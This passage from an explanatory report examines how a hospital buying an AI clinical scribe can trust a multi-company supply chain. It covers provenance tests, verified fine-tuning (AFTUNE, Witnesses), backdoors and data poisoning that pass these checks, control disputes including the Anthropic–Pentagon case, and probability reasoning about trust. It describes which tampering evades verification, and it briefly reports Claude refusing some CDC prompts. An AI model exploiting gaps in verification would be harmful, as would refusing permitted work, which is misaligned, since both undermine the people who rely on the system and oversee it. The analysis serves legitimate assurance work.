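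This requires the weights of both models, which a customer of a paid service does not have. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a test that needs only the suspect model's responses or text it has written. The test works because a language model retains a faint record of the order of its training data. If the suspect model's output correlates with the order in a developer's training log, the suspect probably descends from that developer's model. A customer would need the developer's help to run this test, because it depends on the log.

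Either test can only confirm or reject an ancestor that someone has thought to check. Cursor's customers would have needed to suspect Kimi K2.5 before they could test for it. A test for a shared random start would also miss a model that began from new random weights and was trained on another model's output. Even a correct match leaves most of the model's history unknown. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that statistical evidence that a model was trained on certain data does not rule out additional, undeclared data.

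### Does a service run the model it advertises?

A cloud host can save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one its customers pay for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptography can do for AI, says it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while running, or being suspected of running, another.

If a model's weights are open, an outsider can check whether a service that advertises the model is really running it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of Meta's Llama models, and tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. For 11 of the 31 services, they could not. A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because compressing a model to save memory also changes its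 answers. The count is also two years old, so it is a poor guide to what services run now.

If the model is closed, the hospital has no independent copy to compare it against, but it could play the same recorded consultations to its scribe every month. A marked change in the notes would suggest that something upstream had changed, but the hospital would not know what had changed or whether the original model was the one advertised.

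Tests can do more if the provider cooperates. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, SVIP, in which the provider returns some of the model's internal states along with its answers, and the customer uses those states to check the model's identity. SVIP can detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it doesn't show how the right model was trained. To show that, the provider has to produce evidence during training.

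### Hashes and signatures

The simplest such evidence is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file to identify it. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. A base-model developer can publish the hash of its weights. The fine-tuning company can then compute the hash of the file it downloaded and check that they match.

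To show who published the hash, the developer signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Hashing and checking take almost no computation compared with training. The recipient still has to trust that the public key belongs to the developer and that no one has stolen the secret key. If someone had planted a backdoor in the weights before the developer hashed them, the hash and signature checks would both still succeed.

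Companies can pass a signed hash down the chain with a bill of materials. Comparing hashes would have quickly shown whether two companies in the scribe's chain had bought an identical file of recordings, but not whether two different files overlapped. The hospital cannot use a hash to check the scribe itself, because it never receives the model as a file.

### Attestation by secure hardware

An attestation is a signed statement, checkable by others, that someone carried out a step in a certain way. Some computer chips contain a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine so that even the machine's operator cannot change it or read its data. To produce an attestation automatically, the hardware computes a hash of the program and signs it. A remote customer then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program.

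For the hospital, this could both show that the cloud host runs the agreed model and hide patients' words from the host. But the customer has to trust the chip's design and manufacturer. Allen and colleagues caution that when such a program fetches outside data, the hardware can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that the report is accurate.

The main obstacle is the size of the models. Jin and colleagues trained a fairly small image model entirely inside a secure environment and needed 211 seconds for work that normally takes 7. Large language models do not fit into the protected memory. Secure versions of the graphics processors used for training are appearing, but Jin and colleagues consider support for them too inconsistent to rely on.

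Their own system, AFTUNE, therefore does the training on ordinary processors and uses secure hardware only for checks afterwards. It is meant for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model that the customer may not see, and it works as follows:

1. The provider publishes the hash of the base model, and the two sides agree on the data and settings.
2. The provider divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. At the edges of each block it stores the numbers passing through, and it sends their hashes to the customer.
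3. After the run, the customer picks some blocks at random.
4. Secure hardware on the provider's side loads each chosen block, checks the stored numbers against the hashes, repeats the calculation and reports whether the results match.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so a provider cannot replace one block's results without creating a mismatch where the two blocks meet. The hardware reports only the result of the check, so the customer never sees the weights.

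The recording made training take 11% to 36% longer for two language models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters. The provider also had to store 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. Checking one block took 21 to 122 seconds.

A customer who checks only some blocks may miss the bad ones. If 100 blocks out of 1,000 are bad and the customer checks ten, each check has roughly a 90% chance of landing on a good block. All ten do so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance of detection. Jin and colleagues calculated the chances for several kinds of cheating with the 8-billion-parameter model:

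| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks where data enters | 97.8% |
| Swaps the whole model at one step | 20% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

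So AFTUNE is good at catching a provider that saves money by doing less work, but weaker against one that makes a single careful change. In the last row, the change fits inside one block, so the customer finds it only by checking that block. The customer can check every block, but this takes more work.

AFTUNE can also check a model's answers once it is in use, to detect whether the model has been swapped for another. Rounding makes these checks harder because different machines give slightly different results for the same calculation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, these differences were about as large as some malicious changes. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for such checks.

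### Proof of training data

AFTUNE gives one customer assurance about one provider. Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, published in September 2026, produces a certificate that anyone can check, which suits a base-model developer with thousands of users it has never met.

The trainer runs a recording program during training. At every weight update, the program stores short fingerprints of the model before and after, and a hash of the data used. Each record contains a hash of the previous one and is signed with a key that the program uses only once, so nobody can later remove or rewrite a record unnoticed. Once a record is fixed, a random draw determines whether the program must repeat that update and compare the results. In the main experiments, it repeated 1% of updates.

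Hashing billions of weights in full at every update would be too slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix *W* by a fixed matrix *Q* with far fewer columns and hashes the much smaller product *WQ*. A cheater could try to alter *W* without altering *WQ*, but Liu and Sharma prove that this requires changing many weights. The random checks catch such widespread changes more easily than changes to a few weights.

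The person checking the certificate can do so without repeating the training. They verify the signatures and the chain of records, and confirm that the finished model matches a fingerprint in the chain and that the random checks followed the rules and succeeded. They can also hash a passage of their own and search the records for it. This would help detect overlap between training data and test questions, which no company in Wan and colleagues' Index discloses. A developer of an open-weight model could show, without publishing its training data, that the data did not contain the test questions. But because the search finds only exact matches, it would presumably miss reworded questions.

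For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the recording increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Repeating 1% of the updates almost always caught data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective. A trainer who falsifies one update will usually escape the random check, but the chance of escaping with *k* false updates is 0.99ᵏ, which is below 1% for 500 updates.

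The certificate still requires trust in the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and make the engineering assumption that the trainer cannot copy, imitate or alter it, though a determined company might manage to. They describe a stricter version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proof, but the fast results do not come from that version.

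Witnesses would also cover only part of the scribe's chain. The checker needs the finished weights, so it does not work for a model that customers can reach only through a paid service. It also takes the starting weights as given, so a certificate from the fine-tuning company would not show how the base model was made, and each company would have to supply its own. Liu and Sharma tested models of up to about 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the ones a seller would probably choose.

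### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust special hardware or a recording program. The prover publishes hashes of the secret inputs, such as the weights, and supplies a mathematical proof that the stated result follows from those inputs. The verifier can check the proof quickly without learning the inputs, but must still trust the cryptography and whoever vouches that the published hash belongs to the right model or dataset. Buyers also need to check that a proof described as "zero-knowledge" hides the inputs, because Allen and colleagues note that people in the blockchain industry often use the term for proofs that are merely short.

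A proof takes little computation to check but much more to produce. Jin and colleagues report that leading systems need thousands of times as much computation as the original calculation, and that one added up to 15 minutes per token written by a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 300-token summary could take 75 hours. For training, Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, about 1/200 the size of their own largest model. For now, a hospital cannot expect proofs of this kind for a language model.

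### What a proven history leaves open

Even if costs fell and every company in the scribe's chain could prove exactly what it did, some faults that tests miss would still get through. If the base-model developer's declared dataset already contained 250 poisoned documents, the developer would train on them honestly and its certificate would be valid. AFTUNE has the same limit, because the customer supplies the data and the system checks only that the provider used it. Proof would help once someone had identified the poisoned documents, because every company with searchable records could then find out whether its model had been trained on them.

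Proving which data and algorithm were used may not even rule out a deliberate backdoor, since the dishonest trainer described by Goldwasser and colleagues tampers only with the random numbers. They suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove it drew them properly, or several parties could generate them together. Any of these would address the risk from a provider that only rents out computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a provider that also contributes expertise much harder to deal with, because the customer then has no agreed procedure to check the work against. The scribe's fine-tuning company is such a provider, since the hospital would not know how to specify the training.

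Most faults in a scribe will have more ordinary causes. The fine-tuning company could prove that it trained the agreed base model on exactly the transcripts it listed, without skipping a step. But if none of those transcripts showed a doctor changing their mind about a treatment, the scribe might still record an injection that the patient never had, even though the proof was correct.

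## Who controls each stage, and what can change later?

A proof of how a model was built covers only one version of that model. After the hospital buys its scribe, the base-model developer may replace the model, the seller may rewrite the instructions for summaries, and the cloud host may stop running the service.

An organisation can control a component by making it, changing it after delivery, cutting off other people's access to it, or setting the terms on which they may use it. One company may hold all four powers over a model, or different companies may hold different ones.

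### Control over the hospital's scribe

Suppose first that the scribe calls its model over the internet. The seller's app sends each transcript to machines run by the base-model developer or a cloud host, and gets a summary back. The fine-tuning company adapted the model through the developer's paid service, so it has never held the weights. The developer can change the model, retire the version in use or close a customer's account. The cloud host and the seller can each interrupt the service. The developer's terms bind its direct customers, who will probably pass some of those terms on to the hospital.

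If the fine-tuning company started from a downloaded open-weight model, the developer still decided what the base model learned, but it cannot alter or recall the copy. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot see what other companies do on their own machines.

| Power | Model called over the internet | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | Base-model developer and fine-tuning company | Base-model developer and fine-tuning company |
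| Changing it after delivery | Mainly the base-model developer | Fine-tuning company, or anyone else who runs the file |
| Cutting off access | Base-model developer, cloud host or seller | Cloud host or seller |
| Setting terms of use | Base-model developer and seller, by contract | Base-model developer, by a licence that is hard to enforce, and seller, by contract |

The hospital gains little from the download. Its doctors still use the scribe as a service on someone else's computers, and the seller can still update it or switch it off. The hospital would control changes and access only if it ran the whole product on its own machines, and then it would need staff to maintain it.

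### A map of 4,520 organisations

Most buyers could not fill in such a table with company names, because suppliers seldom disclose who supplies them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the industry's relationships from public documents. They started with 36 developers of large models and ran Google searches on each, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". This gave them more than 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

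A language model read each document twice and listed the pairs of organisations that the document connected. It also labelled each link's type (such as supply, investment or ownership) and direction, and whether the link was already in place. Cen and colleagues then merged different names for the same organisation and dropped organisations that appeared fewer than three times. They counted repeated reports of the same link within a month as one, so a partnership reported in ten different months counts ten times. The filtered network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

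Google had the most links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But a count of links doesn't show who depends on whom. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they were in supply relationships, the chip manufacturer TSMC came first. Government agencies and business customers such as Uber were at the downstream end.

Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, HHI = Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is company *i*'s share of all links. If *n* companies had equal shares, the index would be 1/*n*, so 1/HHI is the number of companies with equal shares that would give the same index. That number was 27.6 for links involving models, although 1,204 companies took part, and 18.4 for chips and computing, where 740 took part. These figures are based on shares of reported links, and Cen and colleagues think shares of revenue would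 probably look more concentrated.

They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The share held by the best-connected tenth of companies has grown since the end of 2023. However, 1/HHI has also risen, which means that more companies share the links.

A chokepoint is an organisation whose failure would disrupt many others. Cen and colleagues looked for chokepoints by dividing the network into clusters and counting how many organisations in other clusters each organisation dealt with. Google came first overall with 574, OpenAI came first for models and NVIDIA for computing. But a company with many links may still be easy to replace, and the map doesn't show how hard switching is. If the scribe's seller could switch from OpenAI's models to Google's in an afternoon, OpenAI's position in the network would matter little to the hospital.

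Cen and colleagues checked five details of each of 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. In 45 cases, all five matched the source. Four others could not be checked, for instance because the page had disappeared, and the last had the wrong status. The links on the map are therefore mostly accurate, but the check did not measure how many links are missing. Public documents omit private deals, and the searches were in English and centred on large developers, so the hospital's data supplier and fine-tuning company might not appear on the map.

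### A new model under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the same questions. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%. The share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. OpenAI had announced the new version, but it automatically moved customers to it if they had asked for "GPT-4" without specifying a date. Those customers could have known that the model had changed without knowing that their own software would stop working.

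Those versions are long out of date, and critics replied that the results showed a change in behaviour, not necessarily a loss of ability. That distinction may not help a company that builds on the model. If the seller's software requires summaries in a fixed format, a model that writes better notes but labels its headings differently could leave the allergies field empty. The hospital's good experience with the old version would also be weaker evidence about the new one.

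### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Control of a component can shift even when the component stays the same. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Cen and colleagues list Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all competitors of Meta, among Scale's customers at about that time. A company that labels training data can learn a lot about what its customers are trying to build, so these customers now had to consider whether Meta might learn it too.

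Within days of Meta buying a stake in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, although it had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI was also ending its work with Scale but said it had started doing so before the deal, so Meta's stake doesn't explain every departure. Leaving could protect a customer's future projects but not the information Scale already had.

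### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer them, including to any foreign person anywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the government did not publish the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed it, and that the official in charge of export controls said no review was required.

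Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Holds Talks With US in Bid to Lift Curbs* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. It presumably did so because an online service can't quickly sort its users by nationality. In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), and then lifted the controls on both models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

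A scribe that called Fable 5 would have lost its model for nearly three weeks. An English hospital using the scribe would have had no say, since neither the hospital nor the scribe's seller was involved in the dispute. The order worked because customers reach these models through machines that Anthropic can disconnect. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could have banned their use, but existing copies would have kept working.

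### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned what a supplier can do to a model after delivery. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the background. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk.

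In the memorandum that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and said the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might interfere if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

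The government offered the district court no evidence against Anthropic's account of how it delivers and updates Claude. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and afterwards cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its distrust of the company. On 27 August 2026 the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

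An appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard a parallel case under a different law and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority answered the kill-switch argument by writing that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The district court described one such incident from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its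 partners resolved the problem.

The opposite results partly reflect different legal definitions. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The majority in Washington read the law in its case as covering anyone who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required deliberate subversion and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

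The two sides were largely arguing about different powers. Anthropic's evidence concerned changes to a copy it had already delivered, and the evidence on that point clearly favours Anthropic. The appeals court was more concerned with the next version, which only Anthropic can make and which the Pentagon would eventually need. The Pentagon can test that version and reject it, but its tests could miss a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. But this worry applies to every supplier, and the district court found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

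The hospital is worse off than the Pentagon in this respect. If its scribe calls a model over the internet, it may start using a new version that no one at the hospital has tested.

Other customers lost access to Claude because of the dispute, although Anthropic had not withdrawn it. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within days the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large network of hospitals, suspended access.

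### Why ownership is a poor guide to control

The US government stopped both military and civilian use of Anthropic's models without owning any of the company. Google and Amazon Web Services each own at least 10% of Anthropic, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), but their stakes did not protect other customers from losing access. Shares may bring votes or profits, but control over a model depends more directly on who holds the weights, who runs the machines, and what the contracts and the law allow.

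Companies in this industry also influence one another in several ways at once. Cen and colleagues found reports of investment linking Google and Anthropic in 40 different months, and reports of one supplying the other in 34. David Widder, who studies AI supply chains at the University of Texas at Austin, described similar arrangements in Marketplace's *Regulating the tangled AI supply chain* (2026): NVIDIA invests in companies that then buy more of its chips, and large cloud companies run start-up programmes that require members to use their computing. A start-up that can't easily move to another cloud may have to do what its provider wants even if the provider owns none of its shares.

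Meta's stake in Scale was just under half and reportedly carried no votes, but Google apparently still considered it reason enough to stop working with Scale. A developer that publishes an open-weight model may own the copyright but be unable to change copies on other people's computers. Lawmakers who want to attach duties to "control" therefore have to specify which power they mean.

### Fixed versions, notice and second suppliers

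The hospital could require the seller to use a fixed version of the model and replace it only after the hospital has tested the new one. This is close to what the Pentagon had. But the seller can promise this only if the developer offers fixed versions and keeps them running long enough, and several developers in Wan and colleagues' Index don't disclose their policy on this. The contract should also cover the seller's own instructions to the model, because rewriting them can change a summary as much as a new model can.

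A fixed version keeps its faults. If the developer discovers that the model confuses two drug names, the hospital will want the correction quickly. A model left unchanged for years also won't have been trained on the names of new drugs. The hospital therefore needs a quick test for urgent corrections as well as a thorough one for ordinary updates.

Advance notice gives the hospital time to run these tests, but each company in the chain may use up some of that time. Suppose the base-model developer gives 30 days' notice of a change. If the fine-tuning company takes 10 days to adapt its model and the seller takes another 15 to adjust the product, the hospital has five days left for testing. A notice period would not have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was disabling its models on the day the order arrived.

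A second supplier helps with sudden withdrawal if it doesn't depend on the same base model. Suppose each of two scribes is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each scribe's downtime comes from a shared base model, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as much. Since a few developers account for many of the links in Cen and colleagues' network, the hospital should ask both sellers which base model they use. It may not get an answer, as Cursor's customers discovered.

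The hospital would also have to test the second scribe and connect it to the record system before it was needed. Even the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude. A smaller hospital may decide a second product costs too much and instead have its doctors write their own notes when the scribe fails. That will work only if its clinics haven't used the time the scribe saves to book more patients.

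## How much trust is justified when some stages are unknown?

A hospital has to decide whether to use its scribe, and for what, without knowing everything about the companies behind it. Calibrated trust would match the scribe's actual trustworthiness, but when some stages are unknown, the hospital can only match its trust to its evidence. It can use simple probability theory to help work out how much trust that evidence supports. The probabilities, gains and losses used here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real scribe.

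### From five stages to one system

Five organisations work on the scribe before the hospital gets it: the data supplier, the base-model developer, the fine-tuning company, the cloud host and the seller. A stage is sound if it adds no fault serious enough to make the scribe unsafe in the clinics. Suppose each stage is sound with probability 0.95 and the stages are independent, meaning that a fault at one makes faults at the others neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five are sound is then 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774. That leaves a 22.6% chance of at least one serious fault, although each company looks fairly reliable on its own.

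The hospital usually has no grounds for assuming independence. Without that assumption it can still work out a range. Imagine 100 chains like this one, with each stage faulty in five of them. At best, all the faults fall in the same five chains and the other 95 are sound throughout. At worst, no chain has more than one fault, so the faults spoil 25 chains and leave 75. The chance that all five stages are sound therefore lies between 0.75 and 0.95. In general, if stage *i* is sound with probability *p*ᵢ, then

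1 − Σ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ≤ *P*(all sound) ≤ the smallest *p*ᵢ.

The left side holds because the chance of at least one fault cannot exceed the sum of the stages' individual chances of a fault. The right side holds because the chance that every stage is sound cannot exceed the chance that the weakest stage is sound.

Assuming that the stages fail independently gives a figure near the bottom of the range, because rare faults seldom coincide by chance. They coincide more often when they have a common cause, for example if the base-model developer and the fine-tuning company bought the same bad recordings. If the probabilities for the separate stages stay the same, this makes it more likely that the whole chain is sound. A single scribe needs every stage to work, so it fails less often when faults overlap. The opposite is true of two scribes that back each other up.

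Safety engineers combine their doubts in the same way. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a method for arguing that a system is safe, multiplies confidence in separate claims if they are independent, and describes adding up the doubts as sound but often very conservative. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on part of an argument that an AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and to be 95% confident in the whole they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each. (Adding doubts is exact when no two of them can be true together, not when they are independent, as the paper states.) They also found it hard to put credible numbers on the components, but thought that trying improved the argument.

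Now suppose the seller will not disclose who fine-tuned the model, and the hospital knows only that this stage has a probability between 0.5 and 0.95 of being sound. In the worst case, the undisclosed stage spoils 50 chains out of 100 and the other four stages spoil another 20, which leaves 30. The probability that the whole chain is sound is now between 0.30 and 0.95. Even if the hospital knew for certain that the other four stages were sound, the lower bound would rise only to 0.5.

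These ranges leave out how stages affect one another. Two sound stages can combine badly, as when overlapping training data makes a model overconfident, so the true chance of a sound scribe could be below 0.30. It could also be above the range, because a later stage sometimes repairs an earlier fault. For example, the seller's software might catch a misspelt drug name.

### Is the scribe worth using?

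Suppose a sound scribe gains the hospital 10 and an unsound one loses it 40. If *p* is the chance that the scribe is sound, the average result of using it is 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 40. This is positive only if *p* is above 0.8.

| What the hospital knows | Chance that all five stages are sound | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage 0.95, faults independent | 0.774 | −1.3 |
| Each stage 0.95, connection unknown | 0.75 to 0.95 | −2.5 to +7.5 |
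| Four stages 0.95, one between 0.5 and 0.95, connection unknown | 0.30 to 0.95 | −25 to +7.5 |

The hospital should refuse the scribe if the faults are independent and accept it if they coincide. A buyer with a good estimate for every stage may therefore be unable to decide until it learns how the stages are connected, such as which companies share a data supplier. The worst case is ten times as bad when a stage is undisclosed.

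A cautious hospital could assume the worst and refuse, but it might then give up a very useful tool. It could also refuse based on the middle of the range, 0.625, but this would treat a lack of knowledge as a measurement.

Lowering the stakes works better. If an unsound scribe would cause a loss of only 4 instead of 40, using it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 4/14, or about 0.29, and the whole range from 0.30 to 0.95 is above that threshold. The hospital might therefore start in clinics where a wrong note would do little damage and someone would soon notice it. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) similarly accept in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* that a person with a low-risk task may reasonably trust a system whose performance is only partly understood.

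### A test that most faulty systems pass

The hospital could test the scribe before deciding. Suppose that sound scribes pass the test 99% of the time and faulty ones 90%, because the test misses faults that only rare inputs trigger. Take 1,000 chains with independent stages, of which 774 are sound and 226 faulty. About 766 of the sound ones pass, and so do about 203 of the faulty ones. Among the 969 that pass, 21.0% are faulty, compared with 22.6% before the test. This is Bayes's rule:

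*P*(fault | pass) = *P*(pass | fault) × *P*(fault) / *P*(pass).

A pass changes little because faulty scribes pass almost as often as sound ones. After a pass, the chance that a scribe is sound is 79.0%, still just short of the 80% the hospital needs. If faulty scribes passed only 30% of the time, a pass would raise that chance to about 92%.

Failing the test would be much stronger evidence than passing it. Only about 30 of the 1,000 chains fail, but roughly three quarters of those are faulty. A cheap test can therefore be worth running even though a pass should not reassure the hospital much.

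Running the test again would not give an independent result, because a set of recorded consultations that misses a hidden trigger once will miss it every time. If the two results were independent, a second pass would raise the chance of a sound scribe to 80.5%. A pass also helps little with the undisclosed stage, since it only moves the range from 0.30–0.95 to about 0.32–0.95.

### What a clean record is worth

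Once the scribe is in use, the hospital can also learn from its record. How often a fault causes a failure then matters more than whether the fault exists. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each surfaced roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that surfaces every five years would prevent 0.2.

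Suppose the hospital checks *n* notes for one kind of failure, recording a treatment that the patient never had, and finds none. If the true failure rate is *q* and the notes are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For small *q* this is close to *e*^(−*qn*), which falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 notes without a failure, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year might still record as many as 100 treatments that never happened.

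That conclusion depends on several conditions, which Zhao sets out for software in general. The uses must be independent. If consultations come in batches of ten so similar that each batch counts as one independent use, 3,000 notes count as 300 and the limit rises to 1 in 100. The hospital must also notice failures. If doctors catch only half of them, the limit doubles. Finally, future use must resemble past use, so a clean record in a skin clinic is weak evidence about an emergency department.

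The scribe must also stay the same, because after an update all 3,000 notes come from the old version. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for carrying a driving record over from one software version to the next, but they require assumptions about how the update improved the software.

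The hospital could similarly assume that the update made nothing worse. Suppose it is 90% sure of this and loosely treats its 95% confidence in the old limit as a probability. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 10% plus 5%, or 15%, so the hospital can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the old limit. Another such update lowers that minimum to 75%. If the seller changes the model without telling the hospital, the hospital will not know that it should lower the figure.

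### When is trust calibrated?

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety argument to the confidence of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine come true 19 times out of 20. Anyone can check those predictions against the weather. A hospital has no comparable way to check its own judgement of an AI scribe, because it buys one only once every few years and may never learn whether the base model was sound. A regulator that pooled the experience of many hospitals could do better.

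Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish how well a system performs from how well people know its performance, and they rate the second on a four-level scale. At level 1, performance is unknown. At level 2, someone has measured it on a similar task, such as summarising news articles. Level 3 requires systematic measurement on the task itself, with some estimate of the uncertainty. Level 4 also requires measurements of how well people do their own work with the system. A mediocre AI scribe could reach level 4, and a hospital could use the measurements to decide which clinics should not use it.

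Trust can also have the right strength for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper suggests testing this by measuring people's trust in a system, making the system worse, and measuring again. If trust stays the same, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. This standard is hard to meet in a supply chain. If the fine-tuning company switched to a worse base model and nobody told the hospital, the hospital's trust would probably not change until the notes visibly deteriorated. Its trust in that hidden stage would therefore be unwarranted even if the current model were excellent.

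### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Even if the hospital trusts the seller and the seller trusts the fine-tuning company, the hospital does not necessarily have a reason to trust the fine-tuning company, because the two relationships may concern different tasks. The hospital trusts the seller to provide a tool that writes accurate notes. The seller may trust the fine-tuning company to deliver a model on time, at the agreed price and in the right format. The fine-tuning company could fully deserve that trust even if it used no examples in which a doctor retracts a treatment.

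The philosopher Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another with a particular thing it values. The hospital trusts the seller with its patients' safety, while the seller trusts its supplier with its revenue and reputation. The supplier can protect the seller's interests while failing to protect patients, for instance when a fault harms a few patients but is too rare to lose the seller any customers. Trust usually also gives the other party some discretion, within limits. In one of Baier's examples, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even with kind intentions. A hospital lets the seller choose its suppliers, often without discussing the limits of that discretion.

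Even if everyone in the chain cared about the same task, their errors of judgement would accumulate. The scribe's chain, from the hospital back to the data supplier, contains at least four judgements about a supplier, not counting the cloud host. If each is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If nobody knows how the errors are connected, that probability could be anywhere between 60% and 90%.

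The hospital would need to trust both the seller's products and its judgement of its suppliers. Knowles and colleagues mention the term "meta-trust" for confidence that another person's trust in an automated system is appropriate. The hospital could reasonably have this confidence if the seller explained what it had checked. A list of other customers is weaker support. If 20 hospitals chose a scribe because the first one did, the list reflects only one hospital's judgement. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mocks the idea that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and argues that other people's trust is no substitute for evidence of trustworthiness.

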